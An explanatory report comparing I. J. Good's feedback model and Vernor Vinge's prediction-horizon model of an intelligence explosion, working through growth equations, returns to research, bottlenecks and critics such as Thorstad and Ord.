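# Competing models of an intelligence explosion and what they predict about AI capability growth

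## What are the two models, and where do they disagree?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which machines that are good at designing machines build better ones, which build better ones in turn, until machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence. The statistician I. J. Good named the idea in 1965, and people have since understood it in two ways. The feedback model treats it as a growth process in which AI does some or all of the work of building better AI (recursive self-improvement) and each round makes the next one faster. Anyone with suitable equations and data can try to estimate how fast. The prediction-horizon model, or event horizon thesis, comes from the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge and treats smarter-than-human intelligence as a boundary beyond which forecasts fail.

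The difference matters most to someone forecasting from past trends. Suppose AI capability has risen along a smooth curve for six years. A follower of Good will look for signs that the loop has begun to speed up the growth, and will extend the curve accordingly. A follower of Vinge can justify extending it only to the point where machines surpass people.

### Good's argument

Good made the argument in one paragraph of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), a paper whose abstract is mostly about brains and artificial neural circuitry. The paragraph, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces, comes down to four steps:

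1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far outdoes the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work.
2. Designing machines is one kind of intellectual work.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines would be better designers again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion".

Good wrote that the first such machine would then be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Later quotations often omit this condition.

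Step 4 needs more support than Good gave it for the claim that a machine that designs better than people can design something better than itself. The philosopher David Chalmers supplies the reason in *The Singularity* (2010). People built the first machine, and it is a better designer than they are, so it can design something more intelligent than any machine they can build, including itself. By the same reasoning, its more intelligent successor can design something better than anything the first machine could build. The sequence continues if every machine does what it is capable of.

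The "if" matters because Chalmers allows for "defeaters", meaning anything that stops a system from using its capacity to build a better one, whether a disaster, a lack of will or deliberate prevention. Chalmers also notes that the argument depends on there being such a thing as intelligence that can be compared between systems, which he grants for the sake of argument. Testing the feedback model against data requires replacing that assumption with a measurement.

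The four steps don't specify a pace, either. Each generation might bring a smaller gain than the one before, or take longer to build, in which case a sequence of ever better machines need not amount to an explosion. Determining whether it does requires growth equations, and Good's paragraph has none. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. No one did, but his mechanism doesn't depend on the date, so the missed prediction doesn't refute it.

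### Vinge's further conclusion

Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982 and published the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes the passage in its *Singularity* entry. Vinge wrote that humans would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that the world would then pass far beyond human understanding. He compared the transition to the centre of a black hole. He concluded that a writer who wants to set a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

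Ten years later, in a paper for a NASA symposium, Vinge generalized the claim. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) describes a point "where our old models must be discarded" and reports that science-fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". His full argument for the wall and the replies to it are a separate matter, but his reasoning is relevant here because it draws on Good's.

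Vinge's 1993 paper quotes Good's paragraph and endorses it. Vinge says Good "captured the essence of the runaway" but did not pursue its most disturbing consequences. Vinge's own account is close to the feedback model. He predicts that once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress, progress will go much faster and will include creating still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. He adds that a machine of Good's kind would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits. For what happens a month or two after the event, he offers only an analogy, the rise of humankind among the animals.

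Good had already conceded some limit on foresight. He wrote in his abstract that ultraintelligent machines will design all the later machines, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" But this limit applied to guessing how the later machines would work, and someone who doesn't know that can still expect them to be better and to arrive quickly.

Neither Good nor Vinge doubted the feedback loop, but they differ over what it allows anyone to infer about the future. Either position could be true without the other. If a loop ran for years along a curve that outsiders could easily follow, Good would be right, but the future would not become opaque as Vinge predicted. The future could also become opaque without a loop, because Vinge attributes the opacity to the presence of a greater mind, however it came about. His 1993 list of routes to superhuman intelligence includes AI, computer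 networks that "wake up", intimate links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. His view doesn't depend on speed either. In his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he distinguished a soft takeoff, which takes years and may have no clear beginning or end, from a hard takeoff, which might take less than 100 hours, and he counted both as passages through the singularity.

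Vinge accepted trends as good evidence about the period before greater-than-human intelligence arrives. He extrapolated the steady improvement of computer hardware and said he would be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, a window that still has four years to run.

How bad forecasts become on the far side is less clear, because his wording changed. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, excerpted by Elon University, he called things beyond the point "completely unknowable". In the 2005 talk, he called them "intrinsically less knowable/predictable than before". The 1993 paper falls somewhere between the two, since it calls the event a great unknown but then spends several pages guessing at what superhuman minds would be like, including how they would communicate. The wording matters because a single successful forecast about the world after superhuman AI would refute the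 1995 version, while the 2005 version only requires forecasts to get worse.

### Three schools

People often confuse a third position with these two. Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist and advocate of the intelligence explosion, distinguished three schools and gave each a modest "core claim" and an ambitious "strong claim".

| School and advocates | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change: Ray Kurzweil, John Smart, perhaps Alvin Toffler | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up, and the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. | Technology follows smooth curves, typically exponential, so one can say fairly precisely when new inventions, AI among them, will arrive. |
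| Event horizon: Vernor Vinge | Human brains have produced all progress so far. Once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will differ in kind. | Only a mind at least as smart as a superhuman one could know what it would do, so the future after its creation is absolutely unpredictable. |
| Intelligence explosion: I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky | Intelligence produces technology. Technology that creates smarter minds closes the loop, and those minds go on to make themselves smarter. | Each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. Progress runs at the speed of transistors and reaches superintelligence before it meets physical limits. |

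Good's paragraph contains the core claim in the bottom row, along with the word "explosion". The chain reaction and the transistor speeds are Yudkowsky's.

Yudkowsky observes that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to contradict one another. Under the core claims, if technological progress feeds on itself, it will eventually lead to ways of improving intelligence, and improved intelligence would speed up progress more than anything else could. If this process produces minds smarter than any human, they could well make the future different in kind from the present.

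Yudkowsky illustrates the conflict with Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In his example, someone extends it to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, to predict how powerful computers will be. That forecast contradicts the strong event horizon claim, because it amounts to guessing what minds greater than ours will build. It also contradicts the strong intelligence-explosion claim, under which progress should speed up once those minds do the building, making the forecast far too low. These two claims also contradict each other, because the intelligence-explosion claim predicts a rapid ascent that reaches superintelligence before physical limits stop it, and the event horizon claim allows no predictions about that period.

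The baseline for the rest of this comparison is a simplified version of Kurzweil's position, called the accelerating-change model. It holds that progress continues along smooth curves, usually exponentials with a regular doubling time. Kurzweil (2005) goes further in "The Six Epochs," the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, arguing that the growth rate of information technologies itself increases because cheaper technology attracts more investment. Growth faster than exponential would therefore count against the baseline, but would not by itself refute Kurzweil or confirm Good's view. To decide between them, one would also have to know whether the extra speed came from AI doing the research or from people spending more money on it.

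### What "singularity" has meant

All three schools have used the word "singularity", for which Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings, including the moment when progress stops accelerating and begins to slow down. He found that Vinge's 1993 paper alone uses several. In one passage Vinge calls superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity", and in a later one he says the essence is the intellectual runaway.

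Three of the meanings matter here. In mathematics, a singularity is roughly a point where a function stops being well-behaved, often because it goes to infinity. Applied to AI, this means a date when growth becomes infinite. Chalmers illustrates it with a "speed explosion". Suppose computers double in speed for every two years of work their designers put in, and machines of human-level intelligence take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the infinite series finishes within four years. Chalmers adds that physics rules out infinite growth, and Sandberg knew of few people, if any, who thought it plausible.

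Vinge used "singularity" to mean a limit of prediction. He explained in 2005 that he had borrowed the word for a place where some regularity breaks down or the rules change, "not necessarily a place where anything becomes infinite". Physicists use the word in a similar sense for the centre of a black hole. Stephen Hawking, quoted on a Long Now Foundation page, said that the laws of science, and with them our ability to predict, would fail there.

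Kurzweil used "singularity" to mean a period of very rapid change. In his model, growth rates stay finite, and the growth curve looks vertical only to people who have not enhanced their minds.

To avoid confusion, this report uses "singular growth" for growth that reaches infinity at a finite date in a mathematical model, and "prediction horizon" for Vinge's boundary. The word "singularity" by itself appears only in quotations and titles.

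### The measures

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which store what they have learned in a very large set of numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the system's output fits its examples or earns a good score. Compute is the amount of calculation this takes, and it depends on how many chips a developer has, how fast they are and how long they run. Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation a given level of capability requires. If a new method reaches last year's level with a third of the computation, efficiency has tripled. The distinction matters for Good's loop because an AI that finds a better training method can apply it on existing chips, whereas more compute generally requires manufacturing more chips.

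A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Most benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*). Once the best systems score near 100%, their scores no longer show which is better, which makes it hard to study growth over a decade. Two measures are meant to avoid this problem.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs an AI on the same tasks and fits a curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the time each task takes a person. The time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. It was around 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading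 model in early 2025.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how difficult the task is, not how long the AI can work alone. It also doesn't mean that the AI has a 50% chance of succeeding at every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

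The measure is also rough and narrow. METR (2026) puts the historical margin of error at about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. METR considers its estimates above 16 hours unreliable because its current tasks are too easy to measure such long horizons precisely. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

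The Epoch Capabilities Index, maintained by the research group Epoch AI, instead merges 41 benchmarks into one scale. Results from models that took the same tests show which tests are harder, and a model scores higher by doing well on the harder ones. Because different models have taken overlapping sets of tests, the index can compare an old model with a new one even if the two never took the same test. The scale has no natural zero or maximum, and only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

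When the index came out, a gain of five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. As long as that holds, linear growth on the index and exponential growth in the time horizon are the same trend in different units, so steady progress on one chart can look explosive on the other. Agreement between the two is also weaker evidence than it might seem, because Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists METR's time horizons among the index's inputs.

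## When does self-improvement speed itself up?

Good wrote that once machines could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. His premises don't specify how fast the machines would improve, so his conclusion needs another premise about returns, meaning how much better each machine is than the last and how much work that improvement takes.

Chalmers wrote a parody of Good's argument after a teacher in the audience at a Berkeley discussion told him that the same reasoning might apply to teaching. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and by the same reasoning a "teaching explosion" would unquestionably follow. Chalmers suggests that this may fail because a teacher who is 10% better need not produce pupils who are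 10% better at teaching. The capacity of the brain may also limit how far any training can go. AI design may differ from teaching on both counts, but showing this requires evidence about returns, which Good did not offer.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites Good's sentence as an example of conflating automatable AI research with self-sustaining acceleration. The paper calls AI research automatable when AI can make improvements at least equal to those of human researchers at the same cost. Self-sustaining acceleration requires AI progress to keep speeding up even with compute and human labour held fixed. Full automation won't produce that if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough, or if some other input runs short.

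### Chalmers's proportionality premise

In his 2010 paper, Chalmers named the missing premise the proportionality thesis. It holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He called it the most crucial assumption in the argument.

If people build a machine 10% more intelligent than themselves, then under the premise it can build something 10% more intelligent than anything people can build, and so 10% more intelligent than itself. These gains compound, so after 49 generations the machines exceed 100 times human intelligence, Chalmers's example of superintelligence.

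The premise can also fail gradually. In another of Chalmers's examples, a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The gains continue forever, but they never total more than about 21% over the starting point. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) gives a similar example, in which each generation improves by half the previous change and the system never more than doubles its intelligence. The paper also discusses the "complexity brake", an idea from the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. AI systems might improve exponentially and still gain little intelligence if the problems they must solve to become more intelligent get harder even faster.

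Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion, but his defence against them is short. He expects a 10% gain in the relevant capacities to bring all sorts of breakthroughs, and so a gain of well over 10% in the next generation. His evidence is Alan Turing, who he says had a relatively small advantage in design capacity over an average person, yet designed a computer where the average person would have designed nothing of importance.

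This is weak support for such an important premise. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that the Turing example is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when researchers had not yet used up the easy discoveries. It therefore can't show that returns hold up over many generations. Thorstad adds that the example conflates intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but much worse at designing computers.

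Chalmers's argument can work with weaker assumptions. The premise only has to hold for one class of systems, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. The argument also does not require a general quantity called intelligence, because any capacity will do if gains in it bring at least proportionate gains in the ability to create systems that have it. Chalmers gives the example of programming ability. If it exploded, other abilities would rise too, to the extent that they correlate with it.

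These changes let the argument assume less, but they don't show that the remaining assumption is true. The argument also depends on how intelligence is measured. If it succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on a rescaled one, such as the logarithm of the first. Chalmers later replied to 26 commentaries on his paper and expressed mild disappointment that none had focused on the proportionality thesis. He thought the prospects for a full-blown singularity might depend largely on it.

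### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) recast the premise of an intelligence explosion as a question about return on investment. If an AI puts cognitive work into getting more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, how much more cognitive work can it then do?

He illustrates the question with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago in December 1942. Its growth depended on the multiplication factor, roughly the number of new neutrons each neutron produces by splitting uranium atoms. While the factor was below 1, the neutron level rose a little and leveled off each time Enrico Fermi's team pulled the control rod farther out. At 1.0006, the level kept climbing, doubling every two minutes until the team shut the reaction down 28 minutes later.

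The level took as long as two minutes to double only because about 0.6% of the neutrons emerged after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had reached a multiplication factor of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The pace of a loop therefore depends on how long each round takes (the generation time) as well as how much it adds.

Yudkowsky doesn't offer the pile as an argument by analogy. He uses it to sort three views of AI:

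- **Fizzle, with a return below 1.** On many computing tasks, a linear gain in performance takes exponentially more computing power. An AI that invests an amount of work w in itself gets back only the logarithm of w. With w at 1,000 and logarithms to base 10, the return is 3, and reinvesting that 3 raises it to about 3.001.
- **Combustion, with a return slightly above 1.** The world economy is full of clever people reinvesting the results of their work, and it has grown roughly exponentially for decades. AI takes over a larger and larger part of that work, and the growth rate rises gradually. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, who predicted that the world economy would come to double every month to every year.
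- **Explosion, with a return far above 1.** Human ancestors gained a great deal of intelligence without exponentially greater amounts of natural selection. People have never been able to spend the proceeds of science on larger or faster brains, and an AI could.

The evidence for each view comes from search problems, national economies and fossil hominids, not from AI research. Yudkowsky knew this, and proposed that each side write down its return curve so that historical data could rule some of them out. Economists have since produced such curves. Their threshold is also 1, but in their equation exponential growth occurs exactly at the threshold, whereas a nuclear pile grows exponentially when its multiplication factor is just above 1.

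### The growth equation

The model begins with a single quantity, A. In most recent versions A is algorithmic efficiency. Its rate of change depends on its current level:

dA/dt = kA^p

The constant k sets the overall pace, and p is the growth exponent. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, kA^(p−1), which shows what p does. When p is exactly 1, the percentage rate never changes and A grows exponentially, with a fixed doubling time. When p is below 1, the percentage rate falls as A rises. An exponent of one half, for instance, makes A grow with the square of time. When p is above 1, the percentage rate itself keeps rising, which is what super-exponential growth means. With compute and human labour fixed, that is self-sustaining acceleration. (The equation then also sends A to infinity at a finite date, which nobody needs to take literally to use it over a shorter range.)

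Nothing so far explains why p should have one value and not another. For that, economists turn to an equation for research that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^a A^(1−b)

L is the number of researchers and δ their productivity. The exponent a, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If a is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers raises their combined output by only 52%, because some of them do the same work or get in one another's way. The exponent b allows for ideas getting harder to find. If b is 0.5, then once A has doubled, the same team increases it at only 71% of the earlier percentage rate.

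With a fixed number of people and b above zero, this equation cannot produce even exponential growth. Jones argued that technology had grown exponentially because it allowed the population to grow exponentially, and the extra people made up for the harder problems.

AI offers another supply of researchers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop with two parts, in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce and the larger workforce produces still better AI systems. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows how modellers write this down. Suppose that AI does all the research, and let C be the compute available for it. If a new algorithm does a researcher's work with half the computation, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. So the labour supply is compute times efficiency:

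L = CA

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ C^a A^(1+a−b)

If C stays fixed, everything in front of A is constant, and the equation has the same form as the first, with p = 1 + a − b. Ray Solomonoff in 1985, and later Hans Moravec, took the same approach to model AI labour speeding up Moore's Law.

When efficiency doubles, the number of AI researchers doubles, which multiplies their output by 2^a, but the next proportional improvement becomes 2^b times as hard. The percentage growth rate rises if the extra output outweighs the added difficulty, which happens when a is larger than b.

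Researchers often report the balance as a ratio, the return to research r, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If there had been twice as many researchers at every moment, cumulative effort would be twice as large, and under Jones's equation efficiency would end up about 2^(a/b) times as high, so r = a/b. Both r and p therefore cross 1 when a equals b, but they differ otherwise. With a at 0.6 and b at 0.5, r is 1.2 and p is 1.1, so a reader who confuses them will misjudge how fast growth speeds up.

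Cunningham and colleagues reach the same threshold by adding elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a one percent change in one input. A one percent rise in efficiency changes the pace of further improvement by (1−*b*) percent directly and by *a* percent through the larger AI workforce, for a total of *p* percent. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the direct effect alone is well below 1, so the AI workforce would have to contribute strongly to lift the total above 1. Whether it does so in AI software is an empirical question that the equation can't settle.

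### How much a small difference adds up to

Three hypothetical loops each take one year to double efficiency for the first time. Under the growth equation, each later doubling takes 2^(b−a) times as long as the one before it.

| | a = 0.6, b = 0.5 | a = b | a = 0.4, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to research r | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Growth exponent p | 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Each doubling, compared with the last | 7% shorter | the same | 7% longer |
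| Three doublings | 2.8 years | 3 years | 3.2 years |
| Five doublings | 4.4 years | 5 years | 5.8 years |
| Ten doublings | 7.5 years | 10 years | 13.9 years |
| The tenth doubling alone | about 6 months | 1 year | about 22 months |

Ten doublings multiply efficiency by about a thousand, which is large but not outlandish. According to Cunningham and colleagues, algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, which is about nine and a half doublings of efficiency. AI developers were adding compute throughout, so the figure doesn't show what a loop could do with compute fixed.

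By the tenth doubling, the slowing loop has taken nearly twice as long as the accelerating one, but at the third they are only five months apart. Researchers could not distinguish the three loops that early if their measure of efficiency had a margin of error as wide as that of METR's time horizon, which is a whole doubling. A few years of apparently smooth exponential growth are therefore compatible with a loop on either side of the threshold.

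### Thorstad's case against sustained growth

Thorstad argues against a stronger claim than p being above 1 for a while. The "singularity hypothesis" in his title is the claim that self-improving AI will grow in general intelligence at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He grants that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that machines might approach the human level, but he raises five objections to the predicted growth.

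He first argues that growth this fast and this sustained would be extraordinary, so predicting it requires strong evidence, and a past period of rapid growth is not enough. World population grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century, and a well-known 1960 model projected that it would become infinite by 2026 if this growth continued. In 2019 the United Nations expected the population to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

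Thorstad next objects that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, and fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold, and Moore's Law continued only because companies put in more labour and money. He argues that AI systems doing research would face the same difficulty, because the problems themselves become harder no matter who works on them.

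The exponent b in the growth equation already accounts for this objection, and Thorstad acknowledges that many defenders build it into their models. The outcome depends on whether b exceeds a, which a fall in productivity cannot show by itself. In his own semiconductor example, at one doubling every two years, transistor counts doubled more than 21 times between 1971 and 2014, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or just over four doublings. In Jones's equation, those figures imply a return to research of about 5. If research labour had grown in proportion to transistor counts, as L grows with A in the AI model, chip research would have been far above the threshold.

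Perhaps Thorstad's most important objection is that intelligence grows more slowly than the quantities engineers know how to improve. The transistor count of the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad also cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance. If intelligence behaves this way, computing power would have to grow super-exponentially for intelligence to grow exponentially.

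How damaging this is depends on the scale, as it did with Chalmers's premise. Chess and Go ratings are logarithmic. A gain of 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, whatever the player's starting rating, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. A straight line on a rating chart therefore doesn't establish that returns are poor, though Thorstad can fairly ask defenders which scale they mean and why it should track the ability to design AI.

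The same ambiguity about scale affects Thorstad's criticism of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote the growth rate of intelligence as design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one unit of improvement. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to it, p is 2. Bostrom took the second assumption from an illustration based on Moore's Law, in which capacity doubles every 18 months with roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that effort rose eighteen-fold, which does undermine Bostrom's calculation. He also concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, but the effort behind each additional transistor fell by a factor of more than 100,000. His conclusion holds only if intelligence grows far more slowly than transistor counts.

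Thorstad objects that physical limits restrict how long growth can last. Packing more transistors onto a chip raises its energy demand and the risk of overheating, new chip plants cost billions of dollars, and the best transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. A loop that improves software on existing chips can postpone these problems. It would still end once algorithms approached the best achievable efficiency, and nobody knows how far off that is.

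### Do copies count as researchers?

*Rebooting the Singularity* (Kirk-Giannini and Davidson, 2025), a published reply to the critics, avoids much of the argument about scale by counting AI researchers instead of measuring their intelligence. In its growth model, the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency), and no AI has to become more intelligent. If efficiency doubles, twice as many AI researchers of the same quality can run on the same chips. They could work on different problems in parallel, so the poor returns from using more computation on one problem wouldn't apply.

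When Kirk-Giannini announced the paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter questioned the headcount, arguing that new employees bring their own ideas and training while copies of an AI are identical.

Kirk-Giannini answered with the example of a talented engineer called Ava. Copies of Ava would start with no new ideas, but they could retrain and develop some, as engineers do. A company that hires people instead draws on a limited pool, and the more it hires, the further the average recruit falls short of Ava. He conceded that counting researchers in proportion to compute is not correct by definition, but was confident that it is approximately right. The commenter accepted that a couple of copies of Ava would raise output roughly in proportion, but expected diminishing returns after that, arguing that a large company staffed entirely by Avas would be "a literal groupthink factory"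 with all of Ava's blind spots.

The disagreement matters because a small difference in this relationship can determine whether the loop speeds up or slows down. If research labour grows as effective compute raised to a power g, the growth exponent becomes 1 + ag − b. With a at 0.6 and b at 0.5, the loop accelerates only if g is above about 0.83. At 0.8, an apparently small discount for groupthink, it slows down. However, applying this discount risks counting the same problem twice, because a already allows for researchers who duplicate one another's work.

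### How one slow step holds back the rest

Thorstad's last objection is that bottlenecks could stall a loop even when a is well above b. In an example he takes from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues, an algorithm cannot run faster than its slowest component. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of its processes but not the remaining tenth, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster.

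The same arithmetic applies to a research project with ten steps that each take a day, nine of them done by AI and one that only people can do. If AI becomes ten times faster, its nine steps take 0.9 days in total and the project takes 1.9 days, so research goes about five times as fast. If AI becomes a hundred times faster, research goes about nine times as fast. However fast AI becomes, the project takes at least a day because the human step still takes that long.

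The effect weakens a loop long before it reaches that limit. Further improvements in AI speed up research less as the AI steps take up a smaller share of the project's time. That share is 90% at the start, 47% once AI is ten times faster and 8% once it is a hundred times faster. AI labour's contribution to the growth exponent is therefore a times the share, rather than a. With a at 0.6 and b at 0.5, the loop needs a share above five-sixths to keep accelerating. The share drops below that when AI is only 1.8 times as fast as at the start, before efficiency has doubled. A much stronger loop, with a at 1 and b at 0.5, would keep accelerating until AI was nine times as fast. In both cases efficiency would continue to grow afterwards, but at a falling percentage rate.

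Acceleration would last longer if AI kept taking over the human steps. If people did only 1% of the work from the outset, the weaker loop would accelerate until AI was about 20 times as fast, which is more than four doublings. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* describes AI systems replacing people on a growing share of research tasks. Researchers might also reorganise projects to rely less on the slow step. A scarce input remains a bottleneck only while it is a complement to the others, meaning that more of them cannot make up for its absence.

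Compute can be such an input. Researchers test ideas about AI by training models, so a large new workforce of AI researchers might spend its time waiting for the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish this experimental compute from the compute that runs the AI researchers and the compute that trains the final model. Any of the three could run short. High-quality training data could too, although some research suggests that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from existing data.

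Bottlenecks may change a and b over time. Growth could speed itself up for a few doublings and then stop doing so, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that even such a spurt would be notable. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson distinguish a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one, and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety and much easier to defend. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes a similar position. It treats the most extreme takeoffs as highly improbable, but finds it credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change AI capabilities in ways that matter for safety.

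Thorstad is impatient with this kind of reply. The summary of a later interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, lists among its topics why people "keep backpedaling to weaker versions when challenged". The complaint is fair when someone defends the weak version and then draws conclusions that follow only from the strong one. Good said that the machines would leave human intelligence "far behind", and a spurt that multiplied research speed by five and then faded might not do that. But AI progress would still have sped itself up, which does not happen under the baseline of steady exponential growth.

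### Efficiency is not intelligence

The model also differs from Good's idea in a way that no choice of exponents can fix. Good imagined machines that were better designers than their makers, but in the equation A is efficiency, so the loop produces more researchers of the same ability. Ord therefore calls the result an efficiency explosion, or more precisely a "labour explosion", and says that an intelligence explosion still has to be modelled.

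Ord regards the efficiency model as roughly a lower bound on growth, because AI researchers could work on making AI more intelligent instead of cheaper to run, and the best strategy would presumably combine the two. This is reasonable if the model's other assumptions hold, but growth could be slower if copies of an AI work poorly together or there are too few chips for experiments.

Algorithmic efficiency might also accelerate without capabilities accelerating too. In the richer model of Cunningham and colleagues, capabilities depend on both algorithmic efficiency and training compute, and each gain in efficiency may add less capability than the one before, for example if capability has a hard ceiling. They also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as finding optimisations that score well on AI research benchmarks, from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. An explosion in narrow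 capabilities would spread to other abilities only as far as those abilities depend on them, the same condition Chalmers set for programming ability.

The feedback model is harder to test because the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index measure what AI can do, while p in this equation describes how efficiency grows. Efficiency could grow super-exponentially while the index rose in a straight line. Inferring p from either measure requires knowing how much capability each doubling of efficiency adds.

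## Would growth head for infinity, or settle at a faster pace?

In the standard growth equation, a loop with a growth exponent above 1 reaches infinity on a definite date. In the earlier example, the first doubling of efficiency takes a year and each later one is 7% shorter, so the first ten doublings take 7.5 years and the infinitely many that remain take only another 7.5. Nobody expects this to happen, but anyone who fits the equation to data assumes that growth follows a curve of this form. Ord argues that the infinity comes largely from the form of the equation. He thinks AI progress could well speed up for a while and then settle at a faster, steady pace.

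### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Ord replaces the power kA^p with a function he leaves open:

dA/dt = f(A)

If A grows at speed f(A), a small rise dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives the date at which A becomes infinite:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

Growth is singular if this integral is finite and the function stays above zero, since growth would otherwise stall. With f(A) = A² and a start at 1, the integral is 1, so A becomes infinite after one unit of time. With f(A) = A, which gives ordinary exponential growth, the integral is infinite, so A never becomes infinite.

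Some functions lie between these two. If f(A) = A log A, the percentage growth rate is log A, which keeps rising, so growth is super-exponential. But the integral still diverges, so A is finite at every date. A grows as a double exponential, which means that its logarithm grows exponentially. Starting from 10, it passes 500 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and 10²⁰ after three.

The roboticist Hans Moravec had explored this borderline with algebra software in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). He found that any exponent above 1 produces an infinity, though an exponent close to 1 postpones it. Multiplying by a logarithm instead gave a double exponential with no infinity, but multiplying by the square of the logarithm produced an infinity again.

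Growth of the form A log A could arise if AI researchers learned a little from one another, so that each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their total number. Ord found that Kurzweil had made the same argument in 2003. Kurzweil believed the long-run data already showed double exponential growth, and he thought it "hard to explain how we could get infinite knowledge" from a finite world. Ord concedes that the range between exponential and singular growth is narrow, and that duplicated effort or harder problems could easily move a feedback loop outside it. The argument would be weak on its own, but it is only part of his case.

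### A loop with separate steps

Ord's stronger argument starts from the time it takes to go around the loop. In the growth equation, every gain immediately speeds up the next one, but a better training method doesn't help with research until someone has trained a model with it. So Ord treats the loop as a series of separate trips, each lasting one generation time.

Suppose that A starts at 2, and that each trip takes a year and adds A² to A. Over the first four years, A rises to 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. It never becomes infinite, because any finite period contains a finite number of trips and each adds a finite amount. In the continuous equation with the same f(A), A reaches infinity after six months.

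A loop made of steps can therefore reach infinity only if the trips themselves keep getting shorter. Ord's theorem gives the exact requirement. Growth is singular if and only if

- the generation times add up to a finite total, and
- the gains in A add up to an infinite total.

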